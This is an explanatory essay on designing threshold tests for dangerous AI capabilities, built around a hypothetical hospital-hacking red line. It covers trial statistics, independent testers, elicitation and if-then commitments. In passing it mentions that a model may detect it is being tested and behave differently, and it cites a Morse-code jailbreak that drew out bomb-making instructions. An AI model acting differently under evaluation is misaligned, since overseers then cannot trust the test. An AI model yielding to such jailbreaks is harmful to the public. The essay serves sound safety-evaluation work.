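The test for the hospital threshold needs two comparison groups. Amateurs with internet access but no model provide a baseline for measuring how much the model adds, and professional security testers show whether anyone can break into the replicas. If the professionals also fail, the model's failure is not reassuring. Each person gets 40 hours and the same tools, and the regulator publishes these conditions before the test.

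Nobody has to judge the main result, because the records system either goes down or stays up. A threshold is harder to assess when it depends on opinion, for example about whether a written plan would work. The Last Translation Benchmark suggests one remedy. Zouhar and colleagues argue that its rules let a checker recognise a bad translation even if the checker couldn't produce a good one.

### Set the pass mark and the tolerated error in advance

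A pass mark set in advance, like GALE's, also needs a rule for results that fall close to it. Anterola and colleagues describe biology trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people, against a preset mark of 2 times. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 could easily have been above 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful, which may also have been chance.

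*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would make such cases clearer. Developers would state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability, which would rule it out, and whether they had registered these conditions beforehand.

The regulator has a limit of a 1% chance of success and accepts at most a 5% risk of clearing a model at or above that limit. It then has to work out how many failed attacks are enough to clear a model.

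If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a model fails in all n attacks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. Twenty failures in a row are weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time, five times the regulator's limit, would still produce such a run 36% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below the 1% limit, the regulator needs 299 attacks without a success.

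If one attack succeeds, the test needs 473 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to control software. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, testers need 45 trials if none fail and 306 if ten fail.

The lab must choose between these plans before testing begins. If it can respond to one success in 299 attacks by running another 174 to try to clear the model, the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%, even if everyone is honest.

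A strict test also produces false alarms. A model with a success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the regulator's limit, would still have a 26% chance of breaking in at least once in 299 attacks. The regulator could make false alarms less likely by running more attacks and allowing a few successes. It should decide how much extra testing that is worth before it knows which company's product is affected.

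All these figures assume that the attacks are independent. If the lab attacked one replica 299 times and the same firewall stopped every attempt, it would have learned only about that firewall. The method also becomes impractical for very rare events. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without harm cannot halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. For events this rare, designers need a more revealing procedure or a different kind of evidence, rather than a bigger test.

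### Decide who tests

NIST scored translation systems for DARPA without entering one of its own. Similarly, the hospital regulator appoints an outside laboratory to run the test and keep the replica networks secret. The developer supplies the model with its safeguards switched off, since the threshold concerns what the model can do. The developer's engineers may help set it up, but they don't see the replica networks.

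Secrecy makes it harder for the public to check the work, but a full account of a successful attack could help criminals. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report.

An outside laboratory can still rely on bad assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulations should make developers identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For the hospitals, these would include the assumptions that amateurs are the attackers to worry about, that the replicas resemble real networks and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think that many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well. If developers wrote them down, critics would at least know which assumptions to examine.

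### State the consequence

ALPAC studied the translation of Russian for American officials, but people applied its verdict to machine translation everywhere. A threshold should therefore specify what follows from each result and to whom that consequence applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments" because they tie specific responses to capabilities defined in advance.

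The regulator sets three:

- If all 299 attacks fail, the developer may offer this version of the model through its own service for a year.
- If any attack succeeds, the developer must withhold the model until the laboratory has attacked the replicas again with the safeguards switched on, and all 299 attacks have failed.
- If the test breaks down, or the professionals could not get into the replicas either, the developer must wait for a new test.

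Without the last rule, a developer could benefit from an inconclusive test.

The limit should also depend on how the developer releases the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and build it into other tools, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a larger factor. Suppose open weights would triple the number of attacks on hospitals to 1,500 a year. To keep shutdowns below five a year, the success rate must then stay below 0.33%, and the laboratory needs 898 failed attacks instead of 299.

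### Plan the test's replacement

Researchers kept using BLEU for many years after its faults were well known. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the start when they will revise or retire a test. They also found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, which suggests that secrecy alone does not keep a test useful. This evidence is weak, however, because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

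The hospital test would go out of date even if no model passed it, because hospitals buy new software and attackers learn new methods, so the regulator replaces a third of the replicas each year. It also runs one old model on both the outgoing and incoming replicas, much as ARPA's evaluators mixed old translations with new ones in 1994. Otherwise it could not tell whether a change in the results came from the models or the replicas.

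*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that organisations relying on a benchmark to show compliance should disclose its difficulty, any checks for leaked questions and the date of its last substantial update. They could do this without publishing questions still in use.

Updating the test should not change the limit. If the regulator thinks five shutdowns a year is too strict or too lax, it should say so openly and give its reasons. Otherwise, a developer could loosen the limit just by arguing for a more "realistic" set of replicas.

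### When developers would rather fail

Translation developers gained by claiming success, while a developer facing a safety threshold may gain by staying below it. The developer can do this without cheating, by no longer looking for a better prompt once the model has failed. Weak elicitation is therefore the main worry in tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas translation researchers had to worry more about inflated scores.

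The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. The techniques include better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers.

McFadyen and colleagues tested one simple technique, letting models work for longer. They measured run length in tokens and compared each benchmark's usual limit with a much larger one.

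| Benchmark | Usual limit | Extended limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual token limit was adequate for some benchmarks and much too low for others, so testers have to check each benchmark. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally did better with the large limits and solved harder tasks, so a small fixed limit can underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

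Feedback also affected the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. A test of hacking should probably provide this feedback, since a real attacker can see whether he has got in. The case is weaker for a test of growing pathogens, since someone trying to grow one may not find out for weeks which step went wrong.

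The hospital laboratory should therefore let each attack run for as long as a criminal could afford. A gang hoping for a million-dollar ransom could sensibly spend thousands of dollars on computing for each hospital, so a test that stops after ten dollars of computing is too short. If longer runs are still making more progress when the money runs out, the laboratory should report that along with the number of break-ins.

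The regulator could also reverse the incentive by paying the outside team a bonus for every successful attack, which would give that team the motive that translation teams had. The regulator could add a safety margin too. If attackers might succeed three times as often as the testers, the limit in the test falls to 0.33%, which again takes 898 failed attacks to show.

Published research is often vague about how testers elicited a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that tested language models. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's ability describes only one test set-up unless it comes with an explanation of how the testers elicited that ability.

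Unlike a translation system, a language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes repeated failures less reassuring.

### Where translation is a poor guide

Late discoveries in machine translation were rarely disastrous. American researchers may have lost years of work because of ALPAC's verdict, but later funders could change course. But developers who publish a model's weights cannot take them back, which McCaslin and colleagues give as a reason for especially careful reporting before an open release.

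*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that people discovered, only after its release, would consistently give bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. The paper concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a particular harmful capability. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter the next day, but it can't change copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

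This is a good reason to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when we cannot rule it out. Funders of machine translation never needed to do this. But such caution can also do harm. A model that can attack a hospital's network can probably also find weaknesses the hospital needs to repair. If a regulator blocks the model after a false alarm, those weaknesses remain for other attackers to use.

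Translation quality also improved gradually, whereas a red line requires a yes-or-no decision. The hospital threshold sets the cutoff at 1%, although models at 0.9% and 1.1% differ little in practice and 299 attacks are too few to distinguish them.

The danger itself may not rise as gradually as the skills behind it. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With six equally difficult stages, the results are:

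| Success at each stage | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |

A model's average success rate per stage could rise steadily from 30% to 50%, taking its success rate on whole attacks from far below the regulator's limit to above it. Someone who counted only successful attacks would get very little warning. Recording progress at each stage helps, and the regulator could require extra tests once the average reaches 40%, when about 0.4% of whole attacks would succeed.

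The chain can also make people too confident. If one stage is nearly impossible, improvement at the others hardly matters, and for biological weapons the laboratory work may be such a stage. But some stages have several routes, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so an estimate that allows for only one will be too low. They also point out that automated laboratories may make the physical work easier.

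Some red lines do not depend on a measured ability. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, for example, limits what people allow a system to do, however capable it is. Enforcing it requires inspectors who can find out what the system is connected to, and the history of translation tests is of little use for that.

### Can one field's history support general rules?

The most serious objection to all eight rules is that they come from a single field and rely on hindsight. Someone else could draw different lessons from the same record. The 1954 demonstration used hand-picked sentences and still brought in research money. BLEU was a poor measure of meaning, but researchers used it while translation improved enormously. DARPA was flexible about GALE's targets, and the systems kept getting better.

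The objection is largely right. One episode is enough to show that a mistake is possible, but not how common it is or whether avoiding it is worth the expense. Mistakes in a translation contest were also cheap, so the field may have had good reasons to tolerate practices that would be reckless in a test for dangerous abilities. The rules therefore need support from elsewhere:

| Rule | Evidence from outside translation |
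|---|---|
| Name the harm | Where benchmark papers defined what they measured, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. |
| Choose an informative task | In medicine, a substitute measure supports a claim about patients' health only if it predicts their health, as Kaur notes. |
| Use unseen and hard material | Models did significantly worse on new questions that resembled those in GSM8K, probably because they had met the originals in training. |
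| Fix the comparison and the judges | Of the 49 benchmark reports in *HumanVQA* with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. |
| Set the pass mark and error | The calculation follows from probability theory, and drug regulators adopted stricter trials after failures such as thalidomide. |
| Decide who tests | Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, as McCaslin and colleagues recount. |
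| State the consequence | Many AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, but this shows only that the idea is popular. |
| Plan the replacement | Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 43% of benchmarks up to two years old and 55% of those over five years old. |

The rule about error has the firmest support because it does not depend on history. The figure of 299 follows from the assumption that trials are independent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 medical paper, and finds the same problem in reliability engineering.

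The case for outside testers is fairly strong. Volkswagen and Merck are extreme cases that McCaslin and colleagues chose as warnings, so they do not show how often companies mislead the public. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's research centre also listed misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. That review covered benchmarks in general, where developers usually want high scores, but a developer that wants a low score has at least as much reason to influence the test.

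The evidence shows that human comparisons are often badly reported, but not that this has led to bad decisions. The rise in saturation with benchmark age was not statistically significant, so the case for planned replacement rests more on the fact that hospitals and attackers change.

The rule of stating the consequence in advance has the weakest support. Most such commitments are only a few years old, and a fair test would compare developers that made them with similar developers that did not. For now, the rule rests on the argument that a company will find it harder to accept a delay once it has a finished product to sell.
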